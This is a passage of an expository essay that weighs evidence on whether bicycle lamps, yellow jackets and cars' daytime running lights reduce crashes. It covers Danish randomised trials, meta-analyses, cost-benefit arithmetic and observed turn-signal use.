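The second trial tested a bright yellow jacket instead of the lamp. *Randomized trials and self-reported accidents as a method to study safety-enhancing measures* (Lahrmann, Madsen and Olesen, 2018) describes how 3,402 cyclists received a jacket and promised to wear it on every ride for a year, while 3,391 others had to wait for theirs. Participants reported their crashes monthly, 694 in all. In multi-party crashes, riders with the jacket suffered 43 injuries worse than bruises, compared with 83 among riders without it. *The effect of a yellow bicycle jacket on cyclist accidents* (2018) reports a 47% difference in rates.

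The group with the equipment again had fewer solo crashes, and the same kind of correction reduced the effect to 38%, with an interval from 0.39 to 1.00. The corrected effect on crashes with motor vehicles was larger, at 48%. Riders who wore the jacket often had 53% fewer multi-party injuries than the group without jackets, and those who wore it less had 21% fewer. This is what one would expect if the jacket works, but it is weaker evidence than the main comparison because riders chose how often to wear the jacket, and those who wore it often may also be more careful at junctions.

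### Whether the correction can be trusted

The correction assumes that riders left out the same share of multi-party crashes as of solo ones. If they mainly left out the crashes the lamp was supposed to prevent, the corrected figures still overstate its benefit.

The correction is also uncertain in itself, because it rests on a limited number of solo crashes. The 2013 paper treated 0.73 as an exact number. Lahrmann, Christensen and colleagues (2023), in *Projekt Cykelliv*, use a better formula, which adds the two sources of error:

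*SE(corrected) = √(SE(multi-party)² + SE(solo)²)*

Here *SE* is the standard error of the logarithm of a rate ratio, which is about √(1/*a* + 1/*b*) when the two groups have *a* and *b* crashes. For the Odense lamps, *SE* is √(1/18 + 1/50 + 1/51 + 1/75), or 0.33, and the interval widens to between 0.28 and 1.01. The best estimate is still 47% fewer crashes, but the interval now just includes no effect.

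*Projekt Cykelliv* repeated the lamp trial in 2020 and 2021 with a front lamp of 425 candela, slightly above the minimum for a car's DRL. Reelight, the lamps' manufacturer, proposed the repeat and donated the lamps, while two foundations paid for the research. The researchers started with 5,380 volunteers and removed duplicates, people who never responded and people who never paid the deposit on their lamps, which left 1,548 with lamps and 2,044 without. Only about a quarter answered every monthly questionnaire.

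This time the checks gave opposite results. Lit riders reported 58% more solo daylight crashes than the others, but 17% fewer such crashes with injuries. They had 11% more multi-party crashes of all severities before correction and 30% fewer after it. Neither figure differed significantly from no effect, and an adjustment that can reverse a result deserves little confidence.

The table gives the results for multi-party injury crashes in all three trials. The intervals include the uncertainty of the correction.

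| Trial | Crashes with the equipment | Crashes without | Ratio as reported | Corrected ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamps, 2004–05 | 18 | 50 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.28 to 1.01 |
| Yellow jacket | 43 | 83 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.39 to 1.00 |
| Lamps, 2020–21 | 11 | 23 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.23 to 2.47 |

None of these trials is convincing alone, but all three found an effect in the same direction. Their average, weighted toward the more precise trials, is a ratio of about 0.60, with an interval from 0.42 to 0.86. This average mixes results for lamps and jackets, and it can't correct a flaw that all three trials share.

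Hospital visits provide a rough second check, since riders are less likely to leave out a crash that sent them to an emergency room. In the jacket trial, 45 riders with the jacket and 54 without it needed hospital treatment, a difference of 17%. This is close to what we would expect if the jacket prevented 38% of crashes involving someone else. Those made up only 46% of the injury crashes in the group without jackets, so the total would fall by about 18%. For the Odense lamps the counts were 10 and 23, a bigger difference than the corrected effect would produce. In the 2020–21 trial they were 19 and 27, a difference of only 8% after allowing for the size of the groups. With so few cases, these figures show only that biased reporting is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

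The effect in the last trial may also have been smaller because, by 2020, many cyclists in the group without the test lamps had lights of their own. They had lights on in 34 of their 73 multi-party crashes, and only 22 of those crashes happened at dusk or in the dark, so at least 12 of these riders were using lights in daylight. A trial will underestimate the effect of a lamp if some riders in the comparison group also use lights.

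Studies without randomisation give less clear results. *The role of conspicuity in preventing bicycle crashes involving a motor vehicle*, which followed cyclists in New Zealand, found no significant link between how conspicuous they made themselves and their crashes with motor vehicles. It also cites a Canadian and a British study in which riders in fluorescent clothing had more collisions. In all three studies, the riders chose their own clothes. Someone who rides to work along a main road has more reason to buy a fluorescent vest than someone who uses quiet lanes, and will probably have more collisions with or without it. The Danish trials avoid this problem, which is a good reason to give them more weight despite their faults.

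The trials counted injuries only to the riders who took part, so in the terms of the lamp model, they measured the own-safety benefit. They did not measure the benefit to others, though the pedestrian or second cyclist in a prevented collision presumably gained too.

### From noticing to waiting

A lamp prevents a crash at a junction only if it makes another driver notice the vehicle, and that driver then judges correctly when the vehicle will arrive and waits. Laboratory and road experiments have tested these steps separately.

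The evidence is strongest that visibility aids help drivers notice people. *Interventions for increasing pedestrian and cyclist visibility*, a review of randomised trials, found 37 trials that measured how drivers respond to these aids, but none at that time had counted collisions. Fluorescent yellow, red and orange helped drivers detect and recognise people by day, and lamps and reflective materials did so at night.

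Lamps seem to do little for the second step. In *Motorcycle Conspicuity and the Effects of Motor Vehicle Fleet Daytime Running Lights*, Binder, Perel and colleagues sat 25 drivers in a parked car on a test track. A motorcycle approached from about 213 metres away, at 40 or 72 kilometres an hour, and the driver pressed a button at the last moment they thought it safe to turn left across its path. The motorcycle's lamps varied between runs, with arrangements such as an ordinary low beam, a pulsing low beam, two low beams or added driving lights. On average, drivers stopped being willing to turn when an approaching car was 95 metres away, but they let the motorcycle come to between 79 and 84 metres, depending on its lamps. The differences between lamp arrangements were not statistically significant, and only the pulsing low beam differed significantly from the car.

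Geometry may explain part of this. At the same distance and speed, a motorcycle 0.8 metres wide appears to widen less than half as fast as a car 1.8 metres wide, and a brighter lamp doesn't change that. The drivers in the test also knew that a vehicle was coming, so the experiment removed the difficulty of noticing one, which is what lamps help most with.

*Effect of Daytime Running Lights on Left Turning Drivers' Gap Acceptance* (Jenness, Huey and colleagues, 2011) tests the third step by observing drivers as they turned left across oncoming traffic at two American sites. Drivers did not turn less often in front of cars with daytime running lights (DRL), as would be expected if the lights made them more cautious. At one site, they were more likely to take a gap of three to four seconds when the oncoming car had DRL, though DRL did not reliably predict near-conflicts at either site. Jenness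 and colleagues conclude that the results do not support DRL as a remedy for daytime right-of-way crashes in fair weather.

This is a problem for the case for DRL, but it may not contradict the Danish trials. Nearly every driver who turns left has seen the oncoming car, lit or not, and is deciding whether there is time. Lamps prevent crashes involving the rare driver who hasn't seen it. If one driver in ten thousand turns without having noticed the car, and lamps halve that number, the average accepted gap will change too little for researchers to measure at two junctions. Drivers may even accept smaller gaps in front of a car they can see clearly, because they feel surer of its position.

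High-visibility clothing that people notice easily can go undetected by a machine. The American motoring organisation AAA tested cars that brake automatically for pedestrians, using the kind of clothing that roadside workers wear. By day, the cars avoided a collision 95% of the time, and the clothing did not make them worse at this. At night, the clothing's effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

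### Do lit cars hide everyone else?

The main objection to daytime running lights (DRL) is that they help people in the car at the expense of people without lamps. SWOV wrote in 1988 that lit cars might mask pedestrians and cyclists, outshine them or draw attention away from them, but that trials at the time suggested no harm to road safety. If the objection is right, the benefit to others in the lamp model is smaller than it looks, and it could be negative for a pedestrian standing near a lit car.

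The best-known test that found no harm is a 2004 Dutch experiment by Brouwer and colleagues. People looked at slides of junctions under overcast skies, each showing a car with its lamps on or off, and said as fast as they could whether any other road user was present. They took 929 milliseconds on average and were 13 milliseconds faster when the lamps were on, a tiny difference in the opposite direction to the objection. TRL reviewed the work and pointed out that the photographs may not have been realistic enough and that the motorcycles always appeared beside the car, with a gap between them. None of the slides showed a motorcycle crossing in front of a lit car.

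Cavallo and Pinto, in *Evaluation of motorcycle conspicuity in a car DRL environment*, made a different criticism of the earlier experiments. Participants had plenty of time to look at a simple scene, so the experiments tested how well they could search for a motorcycle, not whether they would notice one unprompted. Cavallo and Pinto therefore showed 24 licensed drivers photographs of crowded urban junctions for a quarter of a second each. Each test picture contained three to six cars, with lamps on or off, at or near a red light, and one motorcyclist, cyclist or pedestrian. The motorcycles always had their headlamps on. After each picture, the driver chose which of these three kinds of road user had been there, or none. More than half of the 180 pictures were distractors, and most of those contained none of the three.

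Drivers detected 56% of these road users when the car lamps were off and 49% when they were on. For motorcycles alone, the figures were 66% and 60%. The drop was clearest for distant motorcycles (from 47% to 40%), while detection of close ones fell little or not at all. Cavallo and Pinto suggest that motorcycles have lost their "signature", because they are no longer the only vehicles with lights on by day. This can't fully explain the results, because pedestrians and cyclists, who never had such a signature, also became harder to notice. For them, competition for attention seems the more likely cause.

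The experiment is good evidence that the harm exists, at least for someone who has a single brief glance. It is much weaker evidence of how large the harm is on a road, because the researchers had pasted many of the lamps and motorcycles into the photographs, a screen cannot reproduce the brightness of a real lamp, and drivers usually look more than once. The task also did not measure how much sooner people noticed the lit cars, a benefit that has to be weighed against any harm. In the journal version, *Are car daytime running lights detrimental to motorcycle conspicuity?*, the researchers accept that the overall safety effect of car DRL is positive and ask for more attention to the people the lights put at a disadvantage.

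Brightness may matter more than whether the lamp is on. Cavallo and Pinto cite a 1992 experiment by Cobb in real traffic conditions, in which DRL made cars easier to perceive in cloudy weather without making motorcycles harder to perceive, as long as no lamp exceeded 600 candela. Rumar gives the UN limit as 800 candela. In *Discomfort of bright DRL in the transition phase*, Peier (2025) reports a field test at the Technical University of Darmstadt with the lamp maker Valeo. DRL below 400 candela seemed visible enough even in light above 1,000 lux, and he raises the possibility of lamps that dim automatically to suit the conditions. Another remedy is to give motorcycles distinctive lighting. In *Influence of headlight design on sensory conspicuity of powered two wheelers*, Pinto and Cavallo tested a triangle of lamps, a lit helmet and a coloured headlamp among cars with DRL, and found that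 yellow headlamps made the motorcycles more conspicuous.

The same problem arises among cyclists. Lahrmann, Madsen and Olesen expect each rider's benefit from a lamp or jacket to shrink as more riders adopt one, because people notice whatever stands out from its surroundings. They also expect the risk to rise somewhat for riders who use neither. They think total crashes would still fall, but by less than the trials suggest. No trial has tested this, because a few thousand equipped riders are too few to change how a whole city's traffic looks.

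### Signals handed out and signals chosen

The results of the three Danish trials are evidence that being noticed changes what other people do. But because the researchers supplied the signal in all three, the results can't show whether anyone would have provided it unprompted. What the riders did with their equipment gives some idea of whether they would have.

The Odense lamps came on automatically, but riders had to decide to wear the jacket before each ride. They had promised to wear it every time, yet on average they wore it or some other fluorescent garment on only 77% of rides. They wore it most in November, the first month, and least in July. In the 2020–21 trial, 369 of the 2,702 people who drew a lamp never paid the refundable 100-kroner deposit for it, although the lamp cost 600 kroner in shops. Automatic lamps can still fail, and 27% of the riders who completed the final questionnaire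 of *Projekt Cykelliv* reported that theirs had not worked throughout.

These riders had volunteered for a study of visibility, and they stood to gain from being seen, since a cyclist is usually hurt worse than the driver in a collision with a car. No trial has tested people whose signal protects only others.

Cyclists who were not in any trial were even less reliable. In 2004, the Danish Cyclists' Federation counted riders during the hours when the law requires lights and found that 29% were riding without them. By 2009 the share had fallen to 16%. According to Madsen and colleagues, the federation and the police attributed the drop to the spread of lamps that stay on the bicycle and light up whenever it moves.

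## Crash statistics on daytime running lights

The Danish cyclists drew lots for their equipment, but only a few thousand took part, and the results depended on which crashes they chose to report. Researchers who study cars have police records of hundreds of thousands of crashes, but laws, employers or manufacturers, rather than chance, determined which cars had daytime running lights (DRL). The researchers must therefore estimate how many crashes the lit cars would have had without the lamps.

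### Crashes that a lamp can and cannot affect

Daytime running lights can prevent only *multi-party daytime crashes*, which happen in daylight and involve more than one road user. They can't help a driver who skids into a tree on an empty road, and at night cars should have their headlamps on anyway. Researchers therefore usually use single-party and night-time crashes as a baseline, because these roughly reflect how much, when and how well people drive a group of cars. If cars with the lights on have fewer multi-party daytime crashes than the baseline predicts, researchers attribute the difference to the lights.

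NHTSA's *A Preliminary Assessment of the Crash-Reducing Effectiveness of Passenger Car Daytime Running Lamps* (2000) provides the counts below, which are from Florida in 1995 and 1996. They compare cars from models that had recently gained daytime running lights with slightly older cars of the same models without them.

| Cars | Time | Two-vehicle crashes | Single-vehicle crashes | Two-vehicle per single-vehicle crash |
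|---|---|---|---|---|
| With DRL | Day | 3,475 | 262 | 13.26 |
| With DRL | Night | 1,203 | 228 | 5.28 |
| Without DRL | Day | 10,001 | 623 | 16.05 |
| Without DRL | Night | 2,855 | 529 | 5.40 |

Dividing the daytime figure by the night figure gives an *odds ratio* of 2.51 for the cars with DRL and 2.97 for those without. Dividing 2.51 by 2.97 gives a *ratio of odds ratios* of about 0.845, so the lit cars had about 15% fewer two-vehicle daytime crashes than expected. In symbols,

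*R = [(MD₁/SD₁) / (MN₁/SN₁)] / [(MD₀/SD₀) / (MN₀/SN₀)]*

where *M* and *S* stand for multi-party and single-vehicle crashes, *D* and *N* for day and night, and 1 and 0 for cars with and without DRL.

The standard error of the logarithm of *R* is the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of all eight counts, which is 0.115 here. The 95% interval therefore runs from 33% fewer crashes to 6% more. The table covers more than 19,000 vehicles, but nearly 90% of the variance comes from the 1,642 single-vehicle crashes.

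A second measure, called *simple odds*, avoids this by comparing multi-party daytime crashes with all other crashes combined. In Florida it gave 18% fewer crashes, with an interval of 12% to 23%. But this precision can mislead. From the same Missouri records, simple odds gave 14% fewer crashes and the ratio of odds ratios gave 27% more. By day, Missouri cars with DRL had 8.9 two-vehicle crashes for each single-vehicle crash, almost the same as the 9.0 for cars without. At night the figures were 2.1 and 2.7. That night difference, which DRL can hardly have caused, accounts for nearly all of the apparent 27% increase.

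A third measure is crashes per kilometre driven. In *Daytime Running Lights (DRL)*, a review for the British government, Knight, Sexton and colleagues (2006) used invented but realistic counts to work out how changing one factor at a time affects the three measures.

| What falls by 10% | Crashes per kilometre | Simple odds | Ratio of odds ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-party daytime crashes | −10% | −10% | −10% |
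| All crashes | −10% | No change | No change |
| All night-time crashes | No change | +9% | No change |
| Single-vehicle daytime crashes | No change | +1% | +11% |

The lamps are a likely cause if all three measures fall by about the same amount. Otherwise, something else has probably changed too. Antilock brakes, for example, spread through new cars in the same years as DRL. American research linked them to 14% fewer multi-party crashes on wet roads and 19% more crashes in which a car ran off the road or hit a fixed object. With simple odds, both changes would look like effects of the lamps. The ratio of odds ratios would cancel them out if the brakes had the same effect by day and by night.

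NHTSA reports an objection by Hauer that applies whichever measure is used. If a driver notices a lit car just in time, swerves and hits a tree, the lights have turned a two-car crash into a single-car crash. This adds a crash to the group that the lights supposedly can't affect, which makes them look more effective than they were.

### The dispute over the Swedish law

Multi-party daytime crashes fell by 11% after Sweden made daytime lights compulsory in 1977, according to Andersson and Nilsson of the national road research institute. Head-on crashes fell by 10%, crashes with pedestrians by 17%, and crashes with bicycles and mopeds by 21%. The overall decrease was not statistically significant, but some of the decreases for pedestrians and cyclists were.

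Two Dutch researchers, Theeuwes and Riemersma, challenged these results in 1990 and again in 1995. They pointed out that multi-party daytime crashes had not fallen as a share of all crashes. The 11% reduction was relative to an expected number of crashes, which depended on changes in the comparison crashes. Single-vehicle crashes had not declined as expected, and crashes with pedestrians in the dark had risen for no known reason. Either change would make the lamps appear to reduce crashes even if they had no effect.

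Estimates of the effect of Denmark's 1990 law depend heavily on the method used. Hansen's evaluation tracked the number of crashes over time and estimated a 7% fall in multi-party daytime crashes. Koornstra (1993), in *Daytime running lights*, recalculated the effect with the day-and-night method and got 20%. Single-vehicle crashes had risen by 9% in daylight and fallen by 13% at night, so the method predicted that multi-party daytime crashes would rise by more than a quarter. The absence of that rise was then counted as a benefit of the lamps.

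In *Regarding criticism about evaluations of daytime running lights (DRL)*, Helmers and Nilsson replied on behalf of the Swedish institute to opponents of compulsory lights, who said that the Finnish and Swedish figures showed no effect or only an artefact. Helmers and Nilsson accepted that the institute's reports had not established a causal link between the laws and the change in safety.

Koornstra agreed that no single evaluation was convincing, but pointed out that 14 of the 16 he had collected found fewer crashes. If the lamps had no effect and each study were equally likely to err in either direction, that would happen about two times in a thousand. This is a fair reply, though it assumes that researchers publish disappointing results as readily as good ones and that the studies don't share a bias. Theeuwes and Riemersma proposed using simple odds, which have the weakness seen in Missouri's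 figures. Sweden's records are therefore compatible with a useful effect but are weak evidence for one.

### What the pooled studies found

In 1996 Elvik, of the Norwegian Institute of Transport Economics, published a *meta-analysis* of 17 studies of DRL on cars, which combined their results and gave more weight to the more precise ones. Cars that used DRL had 10% to 15% fewer multi-party daytime crashes. In countries that introduced a DRL law, such crashes fell by only 3% to 12%.

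Koornstra was more interested in how the effect varied with latitude. In his 1993 paper he fitted this curve to results from eight countries:

*effect (%) = 13.9 × (tan latitude)^1.5*

It predicts 21% fewer daytime crashes between motor vehicles in the Netherlands. In 1997 he, Bijleveld and Hagenzieker extended the analysis to 24 evaluations and again found a statistically significant link with latitude, for casualties as well as crashes.

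The 1993 curve deserves less confidence than its fit suggests, because much of its slope may come from Koornstra's scaling of the northern results. The results for the four countries above 55° north (Finland, Norway, Sweden and Denmark) came from national evaluations, and Koornstra scaled them up because many drivers there already used their lights. The results for the four countries further south came almost entirely from studies of company fleets, which needed no scaling. Before the scaling, the effect was 11% in Sweden and 7% in Denmark, while early American fleets reported 7% to 18%.

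The table also wrongly puts Austria at 40° north; the country lies between 46° and 49°. Koornstra used Austria to test a slightly earlier version of the curve, which predicted 12.6% when the observed figure was 8%. At Austria's true latitude, it would have predicted about 18%.

The largest review, by Elvik, Christensen and Olsen (2003), combined 25 studies of cars and concluded that DRL prevent 5% to 10% of multi-party daytime crashes. In *Scenarios for the implementation of daytime running lights in the European Union*, Commandeur, Mathijssen and colleagues (2004) summarised the same review with wider ranges of 5% to 15% for cars using DRL and 3% to 12% for injury crashes after laws or campaigns. They described the evidence for a link with latitude as "somewhat vague".

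In *Can we trust the results of meta-analyses*, Elvik then tested how much his own choices had affected the result. The choice of measure mattered most. Crashes per kilometre gave a reduction of 11% and the ratio of odds ratios gave 5%, and their confidence intervals didn't overlap. Among the 13 studies of lit and unlit cars, the better-designed ones found larger effects, the opposite of the usual pattern in evaluations of safety measures.

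Knight and colleagues accepted that DRL prevent some crashes but doubted the size of the effect. One American study, by Farmer and Williams, carried four times the weight of any other despite its low score for quality. When the reviewers left it out, the estimate for cars using DRL went from 1% more crashes to 12% fewer on one measure. Allowing for studies that had probably gone unpublished reduced the national effect from 5% to 3%, which was no longer statistically significant. (Elvik's own test found that such an allowance made almost no difference.)

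Knight and colleagues objected most strongly to the European cost-benefit analysis's assumption that daytime running lights prevent 15% of fatal crashes, 10% of serious ones and 5% of slight ones. The figure for fatal crashes rested on just five estimates. Four came from a single American study and showed little effect, while the fifth came from a small French study and showed a 59% reduction. Knight and colleagues thought it more defensible to assume a reduction of 3.9% to 5.9% for injury crashes of every severity.

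### American and Australian cars

The American studies mostly compare cars that left the factory with and without DRL. Owners seldom choose a car for its daytime lamps, which limits self-selection, but cars with DRL are usually newer. In NHTSA's 2000 study, a simple-odds analysis found that cars with DRL had 13% to 18% fewer two-vehicle crashes than slightly older cars of the same models in each of four states, and every result was statistically significant. NHTSA then compared the cars with DRL to Fords built in the same years without them. The reduction shrank to 8% in Pennsylvania and 3% in Florida, and the cars with DRL did 1% worse in Maryland and Missouri. Most of the apparent benefit probably came from the cars being newer or from the way people drive new cars.

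A second NHTSA study, in 2004, produced estimates for head-on and angle crashes that ranged from 8% more to 5% fewer, depending on the method. NHTSA's third study, *The Effectiveness of Daytime Running Lights for Passenger Vehicles* (Wang, 2008), based its conclusions only on the ratio of odds ratios, a method chosen in advance. It compared the same models before and after they gained DRL, using records from nine states and a national register of fatal crashes. It estimated that DRL reduced daytime crashes between two passenger vehicles, excluding rear-end crashes, by 0.3%, with an interval from 2.5% more to 3.1% fewer. The estimates were a significant 5.7% reduction for light trucks and vans and a nonsignificant 2% increase for cars.

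The 5.7% figure is weak evidence. Wang listed 72 overlapping estimates for different vehicles, crash types, severities and definitions of daytime. We would expect three or four of them to be significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone.

The overall result was not significant, but its confidence interval excludes a 5% reduction. However, it covers crashes of every severity, most of which only damaged vehicles. For crashes with injuries, Wang estimated a 3.9% reduction, which also wasn't significant but agrees with the range that Knight and colleagues proposed for Europe.

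General Motors, which had put DRL on all its American cars by the 1997 model year, paid for its own study. Steffey, Lau and Ray found that vehicles with DRL had 4.61% fewer crashes per registered vehicle, a significant result. With the ratio of odds ratios, the reduction was 1.36% and not significant. NHTSA rejected the company's request for compulsory DRL in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 108* (2009), objecting that registration counts don't measure how far or at what hours people drive. The agency also found that, by the same crash-rate method, cars with DRL had 4.28% fewer multi-party crashes at night, when DRL should make no difference. That reduction is nearly as large as the overall one the study attributed to DRL.

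The newest of the large studies is more favourable. D'Elia and Newstead, of Monash University in Melbourne, examined 119,606 injury crashes in four Australian states between 2010 and 2017. CarExpert, an Australian motoring website, reported their results after publication in 2023. DRL reduced the risk of a multi-vehicle crash outside night hours by 8.8%. The reduction was 7.6% in daylight and 20.3% at dawn or dusk, and it was larger on faster roads. This pattern is what one would expect, since lamps are easier to see in dim light and matter more when a car is approaching quickly. But cars with standard DRL may also be more likely to have headlamps that come on automatically at dusk, which could partly explain the 20.3% reduction.

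The safest estimate is that DRL reduce injury crashes by around 5%. The Australian result suggests the reduction could be nearer 9%, while the American comparisons with equally new cars suggest it could be much smaller. There is no good evidence that DRL reduce minor collisions.

### Why one car might gain more than a country

Elvik reported in 1996 that cars using daytime running lights had 10% to 15% fewer multi-party daytime crashes, but that the national total fell by 3% to 12% under laws requiring the lights. If the per-car figure is right, a law that lights every car should reduce the total by at least as much. The ranges overlap, so the gap may be partly noise. If it is real, it could have three causes, each with a different implication for who benefits from the lights.

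#### Partial use before the law

A law can only light lamps that were off. In Sweden, use rose from 55% to 98%. If cars meet at random, the share of meetings in which neither car is lit fell from about 20% to almost zero, so in four meetings out of five at least one car was already lit. Koornstra argued that one lit car is enough, because the driver who notices it can avoid the collision for both. If *e* is the observed fall and *b* and *a* are the shares of cars using DRL before and after, the effect of lighting a completely unlit fleet is then

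*t = e / [(2a − a²) − (2b − b²)(1 − e)]*

The correction raises the figure from 11% to 38% for Sweden and from 21% to 52% for Finland. Both results are far above the 7% to 24% in his table of early company fleets, so the correction is probably too large. It also multiplies any error in the observed figure by the same large factor.

In a collision between two cars, either driver may have failed to see the other. A car with daytime running lights in unlit traffic avoids some of the crashes in which other drivers would have failed to see it, but not those in which its own driver fails to see an unlit car. Lighting every car would prevent crashes of both kinds, so the national effect would be twice the effect for a single lit car.

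The table shows how much crashes should fall nationally under each assumption if a car with its lights on, among cars with theirs off, has 10% fewer crashes with other cars.

| Change in use | If one lit car is enough | If a lamp helps only the driver who faces it | Reported fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 55% to 98% | 2% | 10% | 11% |
| Denmark, 20% to 97% | 7% | 16% | 7% |
| No cars to all cars | 10% | 20% | – |

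Denmark's result fits one assumption and Sweden's the other. Partial use could therefore explain the whole gap or hardly any of it.

#### More careful drivers and newer cars

If careful drivers are more likely to use DRL, comparing cars with and without them will overstate how many crashes DRL prevent. A law requiring everyone to use DRL removes this bias, so an estimate of the national effect would be more accurate. Studies of company fleets partly avoid the problem, because the employer decides which vehicles get DRL. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, fitted DRL to more than 2,000 fleet vehicles and found that they had 7% fewer relevant crashes than unmodified ones. But Koornstra pointed out that drivers may take more care when their company introduces a safety measure.

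This explanation has the best direct support, although the evidence mainly shows the effect of newer cars rather than more careful owners. In the American data, the comparison with Fords and the drop in night-time crashes both show differences between cars as large as the effect people attribute to daytime running lights.

#### Standing out from unlit cars

Daytime running lights may work partly by drawing attention away from other vehicles, as laboratory studies of masking suggest. The benefit to each lit car would then shrink as more cars used lights, as Lahrmann and colleagues expect for cyclists. If lights worked only in this way, lighting every car would prevent no crashes.

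Koornstra doubted that lit cars endanger unlit ones, because no country had reported more crashes among unlit cars as daytime running lights spread. In Norway, voluntary use rose from about a third to two thirds of cars, and the evaluation there found one of the largest benefits. But the lack of reports is weak evidence, since researchers often can't tell which cars had their lights on. American crash databases, for instance, don't record whether they were on.

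Another test is whether the effect fades as the novelty wears off. The 2003 review found average reductions of 9% in the first year after a law, 7% in the second and 1% in the third. But Finland's reduction fell from 25% to 13% between the first and second years, while Hungary's rose from 10% to 18%, and Knight and colleagues concluded that the data show no consistent pattern. The 2003 review also didn't find larger effects where laws had increased use more, though countries started from such different levels of use that this could have hidden a real link.

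Lit cars may therefore benefit partly because they stand out from unlit ones, but that probably doesn't explain the whole benefit. If even some of the national reductions are real, the lamps prevent some crashes and don't only shift them from lit cars to unlit ones.

The possibility still matters for the lamp model, because it reverses the usual worry. When a signal harms others, the benefit to others *e* is negative, and a sender can have good reason to use a signal that leaves everyone worse off:

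*v + s + e < c < v + s*

If a lamp costs 1 and gives its owner safety worth 3, the owner will switch it on, even if it takes away safety worth 2.5 from other road users by making them harder to notice. The combined safety gain is then only 0.5, which is less than the lamp's cost. Every owner has the same incentive, much as diners in a noisy room keep raising their voices. Self-interest can therefore produce too much of a signal as well as too little.

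The danger is greatest with brightness, since a stronger lamp may benefit the owner while other people are exposed to the glare. US rules allow daytime running lights of up to 7,000 candela, nearly nine times the UN limit that Rumar gives. After many complaints about glare, NHTSA proposed in 1998 to lower the US limit to 1,500 candela in stages, but it withdrew the proposal in 2004.

### Who gains and who pays

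The clearest sign of a benefit to others would be fewer crashes with pedestrians, who have no lamps and suffer most of the injuries. The evidence is contradictory. For Denmark, Koornstra's day-and-night calculation gives 22% fewer pedestrian crashes, while Hansen later found 16% more. NHTSA linked DRL to 28% fewer pedestrian deaths in its first study, between 4% and 12% fewer crashes with pedestrians and cyclists in its second, and a nonsignificant 4% more in its third. Koornstra had expected pedestrians and cyclists to gain more than car occupants because they can stop or step aside at the last moment, but he withdrew that claim in 1993 after results from Norway and Israel went against it.

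If a driver notices a lit car and waits, both cars avoid a collision, including the one whose owner paid nothing for the lamp. Suppose that a car has a 1 in 250 chance each year of a daytime injury crash with another car, that such a crash costs €80,000, split evenly between the two sides, and that DRL prevent 5% of these crashes. The lamp then prevents one crash in 5,000 years of driving, which makes it worth €16 a year, or €8 to each side.

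The cost depends on the type of lamp. Knight and colleagues calculated that dedicated DRL raise fuel consumption by about 0.5% while lit, and ordinary low beams by 1.8% to 1.9%. Low beams use more fuel because they draw more power and also switch on the tail lamps and dashboard lights. Since just over half of all driving is in daylight, the increase over a year is about 0.28% for dedicated lamps and 1% for low beams. Commandeur and colleagues add €6 a year for headlamp bulbs, which need replacing twice as often. The table assumes that the car burns 1,000 litres of petrol a year at €1.60 a litre, of which three quarters is tax.

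| Lamp | Extra fuel per year | Cost to the driver | Cost without fuel tax | Benefit to the lit car | Benefit to both parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated DRL | 2.8 litres | €4.50 | €1.10 | €8 | €16 |
| Low-beam headlamps | 10 litres | €22 | €10 | €8 | €16 |

Drivers have enough reason of their own to keep a dedicated lamp lit, but not low beams. Even without the tax, low beams cost €2 more than the driver of the lit car gains from them, although the two parties together gain €6 more than the beams cost. This is the gap in the lamp model where a sender neglects a worthwhile signal. Swedish drivers who complained that daytime lights wore out their bulbs may have been right that the lights cost them more than they gained.

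The crash figures and petrol price in this example are invented, but published estimates of the lights' running cost are similarly small. Koornstra (1989) put it at under 30 Dutch guilders per car per year in *Road Safety and Daytime Running Lights*. General Motors, as quoted by the Alaska Highway Safety Office, estimated about $3 a year for the average driver.

These sums are so small that the result depends heavily on the size of the effect. If DRL prevent 3% of these crashes instead of 5%, the total benefit to both parties falls to €9.60, which is less than low beams cost. Published calculations differ for the same reason. Elvik and colleagues found that benefits exceeded costs in all five policies they considered. When Knight and colleagues replaced the larger assumed effects on fatal and serious crashes with a uniform 5.9%, costs exceeded benefits. Cairney and Styles, in *Review of the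 literature on daytime running lights (DRL)*, concluded that dedicated lamps are worth their cost, while low beams roughly break even.

An even split probably overstates the lit car's share of the benefit. The lamp prevents crashes in which the other driver failed to notice the car, and that driver's insurer would often have paid for the damage. The share is smaller still for a driverless delivery van, which has nobody inside to be hurt. If a crash would cost the van's operator €5,000 and the other party €40,000, the lamp is worth €1 a year to the operator and €8 to other people. Even the dedicated lamp, at €4.50 a year, would cost the operator more than it returns.

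## Observed lapses: human drivers, quiet electric cars and driverless cars

Whenever human drivers turn or change lanes, they face a choice similar to the one in the hypothetical example of the delivery van that loses a few euros a year by lighting its lamps. A turn signal shows other people where a car is about to go, which its driver already knows. Signalling also makes the driver somewhat safer, because someone behind who expects the car to slow down is less likely to hit it, and a driver in the next lane may open a gap. It takes one movement of a finger, and the law in many countries requires it.

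### How often drivers signal

In *Turn Signal Usage Rate Results*, Ponziani (2012) recorded about 12,000 turns and lane changes over 23 months in ordinary American traffic, by drivers who didn't know they were being watched. Drivers failed to signal for nearly half of the lane changes and a quarter of the turns, according to *Study links failure to use turn signals to distracted driving*, a report on the work in the magazine Safety+Health.

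Ponziani's estimate of the harm is much less reliable than his counts. He attributes about 2 million American crashes a year to missing signals, which would be more than a third of the roughly five and a half million police recorded annually at the time. Roadside observers counting signals see almost no crashes, so this figure must depend on assumptions about how many crashes signalling would have prevented. Ponziani also promotes a patented system that signals automatically.

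Other researchers have found lapses on a similar scale. In *Exploring Turn Signal Usage Patterns in Lane Changes*, Jokhio, Olleja and colleagues (2023) reviewed the earlier American and Chinese counts and added one from Sweden.

| Place | Drivers and method | Lane changes with a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | Observer in the passenger seat | 92% |
| Ohio | Observer counting other people's cars | 52% |
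| Virginia | 16 drivers, no observer | 44% |
| Michigan | Cars in a large field trial | About 70% |
| Beijing to Baoding | 12 drivers | About 40% |
| Baoding to Beijing | The same drivers, with instructions to signal | About 65% |
| Shanghai | Cars that cut in beside a test car | Under 50% |
| Gothenburg | 103 drivers | 60% before moving, 33% only afterwards |

The highest figure comes from drivers who had an observer beside them, and it is about twice the figure for the Virginians who drove alone. More surprisingly, on the return leg of the trip between Beijing and Baoding, the researchers told drivers to signal before each lane change, and they still failed to do so about a third of the time. Forgetting seems a better explanation than reluctance, since these drivers had good reason to cooperate. A driver who forgets to signal usually suffers no consequence that would serve as a reminder.

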